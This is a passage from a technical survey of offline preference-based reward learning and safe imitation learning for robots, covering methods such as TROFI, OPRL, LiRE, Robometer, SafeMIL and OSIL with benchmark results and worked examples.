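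Training on a learned reward can produce a better policy than training on the true one because some rewards make the value function easier to learn. On HalfCheetah's medium data, TROFI scored 55.1, compared with 48.2 for training on the true reward. With the learned reward, the value function's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the rewards that followed, compared with 0.14 with the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to look more like the learned one also improved the policy. TROFI's higher score therefore doesn't mean that its reward describes the task better.

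TROFI did badly on twelve datasets for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that uses a hammer, opens a door and handles other objects. Its scores totalled 128, compared with 707 for cloning. Using the true reward gave a total of only 124, so the ranking probably didn't cause the low scores. Replacing TD3+BC with another offline algorithm, IQL, raised TROFI's total to 588.

### Benchmarks that hardly test the reward

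On Hopper's medium data, TD3+BC scored 59.3 with the true reward and 49.0 when every step had a random reward between −1 and 1. Cloning scored 30.0. A method could therefore reach most of the true reward's score on this dataset without learning anything about the task.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect with several algorithms on dozens of datasets. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or their negatives. The resulting policies were often much better than cloning, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

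Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people usually collect data. A pessimistic algorithm treats leaving the recorded states as very bad, so the policy learns to stay among them for as long as possible. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the policy has to keep the robot upright to stay among those states. In other tasks, people stop recording after a failure, or let only competent operators collect data. A policy that stays close to the data therefore tends to behave well, whatever the reward.

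In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and any run that touched the lava was cut short. Cloning failed because it copied recorded actions without accounting for where they would lead. But a pessimistic algorithm reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, because the runs that reached it were the longest.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked which D4RL tasks need a reward at all. They used the offline algorithm AWR to train separate policies on the true reward, the dataset's average reward at every step, and zero reward at every step.

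| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random driving | 160 | 85 | 86 |

The reward made little difference on the first three datasets and a large difference on the last two. AWR copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight and AWR becomes cloning, which works well enough when the recordings are good. The maze recordings contain journeys to many places, so only the reward indicates which destination matters.

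Random rewards did much worse than the true reward on most of TROFI's D4RL datasets, with a total score of 300 against 992, so those results are some evidence about the quality of its learned reward. The 3D game provides very little evidence, because a constant reward scored 33.1 there, close to TROFI's 34.5, the true reward's 34.4, and cloning's 33.8.

This effect makes offline learning less sensitive to a bad reward, but only if the recordings mostly show good behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that broader data can make an offline policy more sensitive to errors in the reward. This is a problem for ranking methods, which need bad runs to compare with good ones. If the company adds recorded crashes to the van's dataset, the reward network can learn that crashes are bad, but crashing is then no longer unfamiliar, so the policy has to rely on the learned reward to avoid it.

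Pessimism also can't correct a reward that is wrong within the data. If every rater prefers fast driving, the recordings will contain plenty of fast driving, and pessimism won't discourage it.

### Choosing which recordings to compare

TROFI ranks a random sample of runs. Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL (Offline Preference-based Reward Learning), is meant to choose more informative comparisons. It trains several reward networks on a few labelled pairs of snippets, then searches the dataset for a pair that the networks rank differently. If a fraction p of the networks ranks the first snippet higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). With ten networks, an even split gives 0.25, a nine-to-one split gives 0.09, and full agreement gives 0.

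A person watches the recordings of the chosen pair and picks the better one. OPRL retrains the networks and repeats the search. Finally, it labels the whole dataset with the learned reward and trains a policy offline.

The researchers compared this with choosing pairs at random on five datasets where the reward matters. A score of 100 matches performance with the true reward.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Pairs with most disagreement |
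|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium-sized maze | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 |

Choosing by disagreement did better on four of the five. The small maze needed only 10 labels and the medium one 15. These labels came from the true reward, and each result is an average of only three training runs.

OPRL also produced behaviour that no recording showed in full. In an open maze, the recordings contained only journeys between random points, but the policy learned to circle the maze anticlockwise. In another test, the recordings showed a cart with a pole attached, moving at random. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the learned policy.

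These policies join pieces of different recordings. A tomato robot could combine the smooth lift-off from attempt 3 with the level carry from attempt 7 and do better than either attempt. But if the operator jerks the plate at lift-off in all ten attempts, the recordings contain no smooth lift-off to copy. Offline learning can therefore beat the demonstrator, but it is much more reliable when the recordings already include every part of the better behaviour.

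In a pilot study, six people each compared 100 random pairs of snippets for the medium-sized maze, and OPRL then drew its queries from those answers. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six also succeeded in teaching the circling behaviour.

### Building ranked lists

Placing the snippets in order also gets more from each label. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which inserts snippets into a ranked list one at a time. If the list already has seven snippets, a person first compares the new one with the fourth. If it is better, they compare it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or seventh. Three comparisons are enough to find its place, and its position shows how it compares with all seven.

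In tests of LiRE, 500 comparisons placed about 237 snippets in lists, which produced about 5,700 ranked pairs. Comparing separate pairs would have covered 1,000 snippets but produced only 500 ranked pairs. LiRE therefore trades some variety for many more pairs. It also assumes people's answers all fit a single order. One wrong answer can put a snippet in the wrong half of a list and mislabel several pairs.

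LiRE also changes the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses each snippet's total reward directly as its strength, instead of the exponential of that total:

P = Ĵ(τⱼ) / [Ĵ(τᵢ) + Ĵ(τⱼ)]

This only works if all rewards are positive. A snippet with a 90% chance of beating another must have nine times the other's total reward, which spreads out the scores of the best snippets.

Because D4RL reveals so little about the reward, Choi and colleagues made new datasets from simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over eight tasks, using labels from a program that had access to the true reward.

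| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry reward | 40% | 44% |
| OPRL | 43% | 43% |
| LiRE | 75% | 83% |
| True reward | 86% | 86% |

OPRL's choice of queries made almost no difference here, while LiRE came close to the true reward. LiRE's advantage came from both its lists and its new formula. In a box-closing task, the standard method succeeded 10% of the time with 500 comparisons. Adding lists raised this to 23%, changing the formula raised it to 11%, and doing both raised it to 52%. In a lever-pulling task, the new formula helped more than the lists.

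LiRE was also fairly robust to random labeling mistakes. On the lever task, it succeeded more often with 30% of its labels at risk of being flipped than the new formula did with separate, error-free pairs.

### Newer offline methods

OPRL may spend labels on differences that don't affect the best policy. If the networks disagree about two ways of dropping the plate, asking a person which is worse won't help the robot deliver more tomatoes. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore look for disagreement about value instead of reward. They train several value functions, each from a different reward network, and choose the pair of runs that maximises

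|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

for some two of the value functions. Suppose V₁ gives run A a value of 5 and run B a value of 6, while V₂ gives them 9 and 2. The result is |−4 − 4| = 8, so this is a useful question, because the answer will count against one of the two functions. If V₂ were simply 4 higher than V₁ for both runs, the result would be 0, since a comparison can't settle a difference that is the same on both sides.

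OPRIDE applies pessimism through the discount factor, γ. It uses a smaller γ where the value functions disagree most about an action, so uncertain future rewards count for less. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, shortens the period that matters from about 100 steps to about 10. The paper reports strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents FB-PbRL, a method that learns from the unlabelled recordings before asking for any comparisons. It first learns which states tend to follow from which actions, and summarises each state-action pair as a list of numbers. It also trains a policy that can pursue many goals, each specified by another list of numbers. It then needs people's comparisons only to find the right goal, which is a list of at most a few hundred numbers, whereas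 a reward network can have many thousands of weights. Finally, it uses the same comparisons to fine-tune its summaries of the state-action pairs.

The researchers found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward's predictions clustered around the middle of the range, and that it led to much lower returns than the true reward. FB-PbRL consistently outperformed earlier offline methods on walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, often with far fewer labels. Its derivation starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of the summary numbers, and each goal corresponds to one set of weights. So although Yang and colleagues describe the method as working without a reward model, it still uses the comparisons to select a reward, but from a much smaller set. If the summary numbers don't capture what people care about, the initial search can't find the right goal.

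All of these methods need someone to compare recordings of the task itself. *PrefO2O* (2026) avoids this by transferring preferences from other tasks to label the new one. However, it moves from offline to online learning, so it doesn't work from a fixed dataset alone.

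## Can both human rankings and online rollouts be avoided?

TROFI and the other offline methods need someone to compare recordings, and D-REX avoids these comparisons only by running bad policies. Researchers have tried to avoid both requirements by using the order of frames within a video, by comparing unlabelled recordings with a few trusted ones, and by producing the bad attempts in a simulator. So far, all of these approaches have relied on human judgement in some less obvious form, and many still use online rollouts to train the final policy.

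### Treating later frames as better

Ranking a learner's successive attempts by time assumes that the learner improves from one attempt to the next. Time order within a single successful attempt is usually more reliable, because later frames tend to show the task closer to completion.

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to score single frames. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of frames from the same video, labelling the later frame as better. In a good recording of the tomato task, a frame showing the plate above the raised surface should score higher than one showing it on the table. The training needs no recorded actions or human comparisons.

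Labels based on frame order are right only if the attempt keeps making progress. In attempt 3 the operator lost every tomato, so the last frames show an empty plate, but frame order would rank them as the best. Rank2Reward therefore assumes that its demonstrations are optimal, so somebody must already have picked out the good videos. T-REX and D-REX don't need this selection, since they can learn from ten poor attempts.

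Rank2Reward's frame scores are also unreliable in places the demonstrator never went. In a simulated maze, the network gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had visited, and moving towards higher scores didn't always lead to the goal. The method corrects this by training a classifier to distinguish expert frames from the current policy's frames and lowering the reward for frames that look like the policy's. The classifier needs new rollouts throughout training.

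On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned to push an object past an obstacle in 4,391 steps and to open a drawer in 6,079. Each task took less than two hours of practice. GAIL, which uses a similar classifier but no frame order, failed at both. The frame order gave the policy useful guidance, but the robot still had to practise.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, predict how far apart two frames are, not just which came later. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the training target is

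d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the target for frames 10 and 30 is 0.2, or −0.2 if their order is reversed. The reversed pairs serve as examples of lost progress. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is the predicted distance from the old frame to the new one, so a movement that looks like the video played backwards should earn a negative reward.

A single frame can't always show how much of the task remains. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that reaches towards a drawer and later withdraws through the same position. If four steps remain the first time and one the second, the network will predict about 2.5 steps for both. They suggest using several recent frames as input for tasks like this.

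With 100 expert videos for each of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on nine of them after 200,000 interactions. It also outperformed the simulator's hand-written reward on nine. But the simulator gave the policies a bonus whenever they completed a task. Without the bonus, no policy succeeded within the same amount of training, although some completed part of the task. TimeRewarder's success therefore depended on a signal that the task was complete, as well as on expert videos and online practice.

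### Reward models for many tasks

Newer reward models combine frame order with comparisons between recordings, and cover many tasks at once. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. From recordings of successful attempts, the model learns to predict the fraction of the video that has passed. From recordings of failed attempts, where progress is hard to quantify, it learns only which of two recordings shows the better attempt.

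A program makes these comparisons from labels already in the data. A successful recording ranks above a failed recording of the same task, and a higher partial score ranks above a lower one. Videos of the wrong task and partly reversed videos also rank lower. People don't have to make new comparisons, but someone had to record which attempts failed, and human evaluators assigned some of the partial scores.

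The researchers tested how much each part contributes, using robots and scenes outside the training data. A score of 1 in the first two columns means perfect agreement.

| Training | Agreement with frame order in successful videos | Agreement with the true order of attempts | Final reward, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
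| The same, with failed recordings added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions follow frame order almost equally well, so that common test is a poor measure of whether a reward model can recognise a failure. The ability to order good and bad attempts doubled once training included comparisons and failures.

One Robometer experiment comes close to avoiding both human rankings and rollouts. Robometer used its finished model, without further training, to score a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy recordings from a type of robot that was new to the model, then trained policies offline. On two tasks, these policies succeeded 2.4 times as often on average as those trained with the best alternative reward. Nobody ranked the recordings, and the robot didn't practise. However, Robometer tried three discount factors and reported the best-performing checkpoint, which presumably meant running the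 candidates on the robot. The model also still relied on human judgement, through the labels on the million recordings of other tasks.

A model like this could in principle rank the ten tomato recordings for T-REX. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three earlier reward models with human evaluators' scores of real robot attempts. The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the right order for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper, so these models would probably be too inaccurate for it. When a robot poured nuts and some landed outside the plate, two of the three models kept raising their rewards.

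The latest models are better at judging whole attempts than at judging single moments. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The best evaluators gave the most complete attempt their highest final score at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would pick it less than half the time. This may be good enough to pick the better recordings.

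No evaluator reliably detected lost progress within an attempt, though. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between detecting setbacks and avoiding false alarms, but it detected only 24% of setbacks. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and two of the nine evaluators whose scores are shown for that video gave a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell. A policy trained on such step-by-step rewards could be rewarded for knocking over the shelf.

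### Why successful videos teach little about failure

In a successful video, the robot moves and the task advances as time passes, so a network can predict progress equally well from elapsed time, the robot's motion or the state of the task. If every tomato recording ends with eight tomatoes delivered, a reward for moving the arms towards the raised surface fits the data as well as a reward for delivering tomatoes. Distinguishing the two rewards requires a recording in which the arms arrive with an empty plate.

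A good carry played backwards shows the plate returning to the table with all eight tomatoes still on it, so reversed videos never show one rolling off. D-REX's noisy runs would show this. Using frame order instead removes the need for bad rollouts, but also loses the examples of failure they provide.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways of getting such examples, which they call counterfactual data:

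| Source | How the failures arise | Who scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Guided robot | An operator moves the arm through a failure by hand, and the robot replays it | A person |
| Policy rollouts | An existing policy attempts the task on the robot | A person |
| Human video | A person fails on purpose with their own hands | A person |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful run in a simulated copy of the scene | A program |

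The researchers adapted a separate copy of Robometer with the recordings from each source, using five recordings per task from the guided robot and ten from each of the other sources. They then used each copy to improve a policy through practice on a real arm. On three tasks, policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40% of the time on average. With the adapted copies, the average was between 60% and 73.3%, depending on the source.

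The original model's mistakes fit the explanation above. It scored a failed pouring attempt 0.77, apparently because the cup was moving, although a person had scored it 0.4. In the cup-stacking task, it estimated that the task was about half done before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training on that reward cut the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Robometer had already been trained on many failures in other tasks, but that training evidently didn't enable it to detect failure in this one.

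The experiment is too small to show which source is best, since the best and worst differ by only eight successes over 60 trials each. Ten policy rollouts per task improved the reward model's ordering of attempts, but twenty left it worse than with no adaptation. Training also ran longer on the larger sets, which may have caused the decline. People still scored three of the four kinds of failure and labelled each practice attempt as a success or failure.

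Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, learn from failures without giving each moment a score. Successful videos use time as their measure of progress, as before. For a video in which a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, annotators mark the moments before the drop, after it, and after the recovery. The predicted progress p after the drop then has the penalty

max(0, p − min(before, recovered) + m)²

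where m is the smallest acceptable fall in progress. If the model predicts 0.6 both before the drop and after the recovery, and m is 0.1, a prediction of 0.7 for the dropped cup costs 0.04, while a prediction of 0.5 or less costs nothing.

After 30 minutes of practice on real robots, policies trained with this reward succeeded 60% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a reward given only on success. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90%, 81.7% and 66.7%. But the method's extra information comes from event labels that people and GPT-5.6 Sol each added to the recordings. They agreed on the main type of event in 88% of the 8,146 recordings from one source, and other people settled the disagreements. *Yuheng* (2026) needs only one reference demonstration with a progress scale marked on it, but someone still has to choose both.

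### Comparing recordings with a few trusted ones

If someone can identify a few expert recordings, a learner can score the others by their similarity to these. ORIL, which Zolna and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a classifier to distinguish expert states from unlabelled ones and uses its output as the reward. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on all the recordings.

The unlabelled recordings may include good attempts, and an ordinary classifier would learn to mark these down. *Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for this. If D is the classifier's estimate that a state is expert behaviour, and η is the share of the unlabelled data that is as good as the expert's, the loss is

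L = η E[−log D] + E′[−log(1 − D)] − η E[−log(1 − D)]

where E averages over the expert data and E′ over the unlabelled data. The second term treats all unlabelled data as bad. The third uses the expert data to estimate how much of that penalty falls on good behaviour, and subtracts it.

Suppose the plate is level in 80% of the expert's steps and 20% of the steps in bad attempts, and that 30% of the unlabelled data is good. An ordinary classifier that weights the expert and unlabelled data equally scores a level plate 0.68 and a tilted plate 0.24. The corrected classifier scores them 0.63 and 0.10, a wider gap. But someone has to set or estimate η, which requires some idea of how good the unlabelled data are.

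DWBC (Xu et al., 2022) uses a similar classifier to weight each recorded action in behavioural cloning, giving more weight to actions that look like the expert's. It therefore needs neither a reward nor a value function, but it also can't credit an action for good results later on.

OTR, from Luo and colleagues in 2023, uses *optimal transport* to match the steps of an unlabelled recording with the steps of an expert recording. It makes the total distance between matched steps as small as possible, while giving every expert step an equal share of the matches. A step earns more reward the closer it is to the expert steps it is matched with. If the tomato robot never lifts the plate, most of its steps have to match expert steps from later in the carry, so its total reward is low.

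The TROFI study reports scores for all three methods. The table shows averages for the same three simulated robots as before, with an expert's score set at 100.

| Unlabelled data | Cloning | DWBC | ORIL | OTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 26.0 | 53.6 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Medium-replay | 20.9 | 16.3 | 64.7 | 62.2 |
| Medium-expert | 56.4 | 55.2 | 83.9 | 93.1 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 102.2 | 48.2 | – |

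ORIL did well on mixed data but badly when almost every run was good. *TROFI* attributes the bad results to the classifier, which can't separate good runs from bad ones when they hardly differ. DWBC did best on the expert data, where copying is enough, and worst on the medium-replay data. OTR's scores come from its own paper, so they are only roughly comparable with those of ORIL and DWBC.

None of these methods needs a ranking or a rollout to train its policy, but someone must know which recordings are expert. ORIL and DWBC got their expert recordings from a separate dataset. The tomato task has no expert recordings. Labelling the best of the ten attempts "expert" would itself be a small ranking, and the reward would then favour behaviour that resembles dropping three tomatoes. People can also mark a set of recordings as behaviour to avoid, which the next section covers.

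Optimal transport also works poorly when the recordings start differently. In the TimeRewarder study, Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the starting positions of the robot and objects, and rewards based on optimal transport did poorly. They argue that these rewards depend on frames looking alike, so the attempts must begin in nearly the same way. Their tests trained policies online, but OTR relies on the same kind of matching.

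### Running the bad attempts in a simulator

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action. D-REX could run its noisy clone inside one to avoid dropping real tomatoes.

ReQueST, a 2019 method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, uses a world model to generate imagined behaviour for a person to label. It targets informative cases, including behaviour predicted to score badly. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested the approach in 2022 on a 3D task of collecting objects, with a world model trained on safe recordings from human contractors. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. The agent could learn what was unsafe without doing it, but the method still needs a person to label the imagined behaviour. The labels came from simulated users in the 2019 study and from real people in the 2022 study.

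In more recent robot work, a trained model often replaces the human judge. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, World-Env scores imagined videos to provide rewards and decide when to stop an attempt, World-VLA-Loop predicts rewards from its world model's internal data, and RISE estimates the value of imagined futures. Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70% in a test with the world model DreamZero, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe this as online reinforcement learning, so it still needed rollouts. A learned judge also depends on any human labels used to train it.

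World models are likely to be least accurate for the behaviour that D-REX needs. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, partly because failures take time and damage hardware, and partly because researchers filter them out. A world model trained on successful carries has little data on how tomatoes move when the plate tips. At a noise level of 0.5, only 3% of five-step sequences contain no random action, so the noisy clone would soon leave the situations that the model can predict well.

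If the model wrongly predicts that the tomatoes stay on a steeply tilted plate, the noisy runs contain too few spills for the reward network to learn from, just as they would in an ordinary simulator with too much friction. More imagined runs would repeat the mistake. Real failures would correct the model, and World-VLA-Loop and RISE use real policy rollouts to refine their systems, but this brings back the trials that the simulator was meant to replace.

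A simulator built from geometry and physics doesn't have to learn from failures in the same way. To simulate failures, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues reconstructed each scene in 3D and replayed one successful demonstration in it. A program then spoiled the run at a chosen stage, for example by leaving the gripper open, nudging an object or letting go too early. It scored each run by how many of five milestones, such as a secure grasp, the robot reached in order. The program therefore produced graded failures without human rankings or bad rollouts on the real robot.

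People still had to define the milestones, provide the demonstration and correct the collision shapes of hollow or thin objects such as cups. The researchers kept a failure only if two simulators gave it the same score, which removes some errors but not those that both simulators share.

With five simulated recordings per task, plain graphics improved the reward model as much as realistic ones did. With ten, realistic recordings improved the model further, while plain ones made it worse than it had been before adaptation. With 25 to 30, even realistic recordings harmed it. Simulated failures can therefore replace some real ones, but producing more of them, which is the main attraction of a simulator, stopped helping after about ten per task.

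## What can be used where a failed trial causes harm?

A reward model can learn what a dropped cup looks like from simulated failures. A delivery van is a harder case, because its policy can have a high average return and still hit people. Suppose the company's reward function gives one point per parcel and subtracts 50 for a collision. A careful policy delivers 80 parcels a day and never collides, so it scores 80. A fast policy delivers 100 and collides once every ten days, which lowers its average score to 95 a day, still higher than the careful policy's. A larger penalty could reverse the result, but the company would have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. A surgical robot raises the same problem if it works faster on average but injures one patient in a hundred.

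### Cost limits

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety separate from reward. It adds a cost function c, which scores how unsafe each action is in each state, and a limit b on the total cost. The learner looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here E means the average over many runs. However many parcels a policy delivers, it fails if its average cost is above b.

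The limit still applies to an average. If b is 25, a policy passes when nine journeys in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 200, because the average is 20. Researchers therefore often also report the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which is 100 here.

Writing a cost function by hand is about as hard as writing a reward function. A safe following distance, for instance, depends on speed, weather and the vehicle behind. Several recent methods therefore learn the cost function from recordings.

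### Learning from recordings of what to avoid

*Offline safe imitation* uses two fixed datasets. One is a small set of non-preferred trajectories, which complete the task but break the safety rules. The other is a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. The delivery company might have 50 journeys in which a driver ran a red light or hit something, and thousands more that nobody has checked. These journeys have already happened, so nobody has to cause new accidents, as D-REX's noisy runs would.

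*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often each action would occur in each state if the demonstrations left out the non-preferred behaviour. It then clones the unlabelled recordings, weighting them to match this estimate. *UNIQ* (2024) uses the same kind of data to train a policy that is as different as possible from an undesired one.

In SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues learn a cost function first and then use it to decide which recordings to copy. Comparing one non-preferred journey with one unlabelled journey would be unreliable, because the unlabelled journey may be just as dangerous. SafeMIL compares groups of trajectories instead, called *bags*. It draws K trajectories from the non-preferred set and K from the unlabelled set. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the probability that an unlabelled bag contains at least one safe trajectory is

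1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.3, this is 0.30 for a single trajectory and 0.97 for a bag of ten.

The score of a bag B is the average predicted cost of its trajectories:

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ Σ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)

The inner sum is over the steps of one trajectory, the outer sum is over the trajectories in the bag, and ĉ is a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1. SafeMIL trains ĉ with the Bradley–Terry loss, comparing bags instead of single trajectories and always labelling the non-preferred bag as the one with the higher cost.

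This label is reliable only if all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. Suppose every unsafe journey costs 100 and every safe one costs 10. A non-preferred bag then averages 100, and an unlabelled bag of ten with one safe journey averages 91, so the label is right. But if drivers report only minor accidents, the non-preferred journeys might cost 60 each. A typical unlabelled bag, with three safe and seven unsafe journeys, would average 73, and the label would be wrong. Larger bags would make this mistake more consistent.

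Finally, SafeMIL clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving each one the weight

w(τ) = exp(−Ĉ(τ) / β)

where Ĉ(τ) is the trajectory's predicted cost. With β = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, a trajectory with a predicted cost of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a predicted cost of 3. This step doesn't use a reward, so SafeMIL gives up the aim of outperforming the demonstrator. It relies on the unlabelled set already containing behaviour that is both safe and effective.

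### How well SafeMIL avoids costs

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark for safe offline learning. Three robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and a wheeled robot had to complete three navigation tasks without entering hazardous areas. Each task had 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones.

The table shows average costs relative to a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. A policy at zero is as safe as that one, and lower is safer. The T-REX column shows results for cloning weighted by a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above non-preferred ones.

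| Task | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | T-REX weights | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on the first three tasks and on Goal, with returns close to or above the comparison policy's. On Circle, the simple T-REX weighting was much safer. The paper's headline median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline means little, because the costs are differences from a reference policy and some are negative.

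On Button, SafeMIL's average cost was about 10 below the reference, but the worst 20% of its runs averaged 97 above it.

The data also suited the method, because the researchers took the unsafe trajectories from the top quarter by true cost and the safe ones from the bottom quarter. The unlabelled set therefore contained no borderline cases. On Walker2d, the unsafe trajectories had an average cost of 325 and the safe ones 12. Real journeys would include many near misses that fit neither group.

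### OSIL's cost penalty

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows for such borderline cases. Its unlabelled set contains every trajectory with a high enough return, whatever its cost. OSIL compares a short snippet from a non-preferred trajectory with one from an unlabelled trajectory, instead of using bags, and always labels the non-preferred snippet as more costly. Some of these hard labels are wrong, as with T-REX's snippets, but most of the errors should average out. An additional loss gives nearby steps of the same trajectory similar internal representations, which made the policies safer overall.

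SafeMIL only changes how much each recording counts, whereas OSIL also penalises the policy for choosing costly actions. It trains a value function Q_c, which estimates the total cost that follows an action, and then minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))

The first term is behavioural cloning, and the second is the predicted cost of what the policy does at the start of a run. The weight λ changes during training. It rises to 2.7 times its base value if the policy's opening actions have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded actions, and falls to 0.37 times that value if their predicted cost is 1 lower.

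The penalty could make the policy so cautious that it stops doing the task. Burnwal and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on its return:

J(π) ≥ J(recordings) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) √D

D is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the policy's action probabilities and those in the recordings. ε is the most that a single action can change the expected return. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a D of 0.0001 limits the loss to 2 points, and a D of 0.01 limits it to 20.

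The bound is useful only if the recordings have high returns. Also, OSIL in practice minimises the average difference rather than the largest, so the policy can still differ sharply from the recordings in rare states. The researchers consider this usually acceptable because the policy seldom visits those states. It is less acceptable when a rare state is dangerous, such as when a child runs into the road in front of a van.

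On the same six tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best baseline. The baselines included SafeDICE but not SafeMIL. OSIL also outperformed them in two tests on Circle, one with 5 non-preferred trajectories instead of 50 and the other with 20% of the non-preferred trajectories mislabelled, although its costs rose in both.

Every method failed when the non-preferred set also included trajectories with low returns. A robot can do badly by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a small set can't cover all of these. The ten tomato attempts would be a poor fit for OSIL because most of them fail at the task itself.

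Both methods reintroduce coarse human labels. Someone has to decide which recordings show behaviour to avoid, though nobody has to rank the recordings or score their steps. In the experiments, a program made this decision using the true costs. On real roads, crash reports and traffic cameras could supply some labels, but they would not capture most near misses. Burnwal and colleagues warn that the policy may not learn to avoid behaviour missing from the chosen examples, and that human biases in choosing them can carry over to the policy.

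The learned costs also have no fixed units. A predicted cost of 3 doesn't correspond to a number of collisions, and OSIL's final loss doesn't contain the cost limit b. Both methods can lower the cost, but neither can be set to keep it below a chosen limit such as 25.

### Certifying the training data

People can tie a learned score back to the real limit by answering a yes-or-no question about some of the recordings. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories went over the limit. Their method has four steps:

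1. Compare pairs of short clips by which looks safer, and train a network to score states with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Score each trajectory by the average of its states.
3. Use the 200 answers to decide how many of the top-scoring trajectories to keep.
4. Clone the ones that remain.

In step 3, the method first tests the top 15% of trajectories, which would include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, about 7 or 8 of those 30 should be unsafe, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be less than 10%. So if four or fewer are unsafe, the method certifies that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe. It then tests larger selections, up to the top 70%, and stops at the first that fails. If the top 15% fails, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

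The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. This guarantee requires correct answers, a random sample, and scores fixed before sampling. The scores don't have to be good, because bad scores should usually lead to a refusal to certify.

The 10% limit applies across all possible samples of 200, including those for which the method refuses to issue a certificate. When certificates are rare, the share of them that are wrong can therefore be much higher than 10%. On Ant, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of simulated samples, and every one was wrong. Haroon and Fleming suggest dividing the 10% by the estimated rate of certification. If the method certifies half the time, at most 20% of its certificates are wrong.

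The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. Across 15 DSRL tasks, the cloned policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12, but the method could certify the data on only four. Cloning every trajectory known to be safe also met the limit on 12, but that requires a label for each trajectory.

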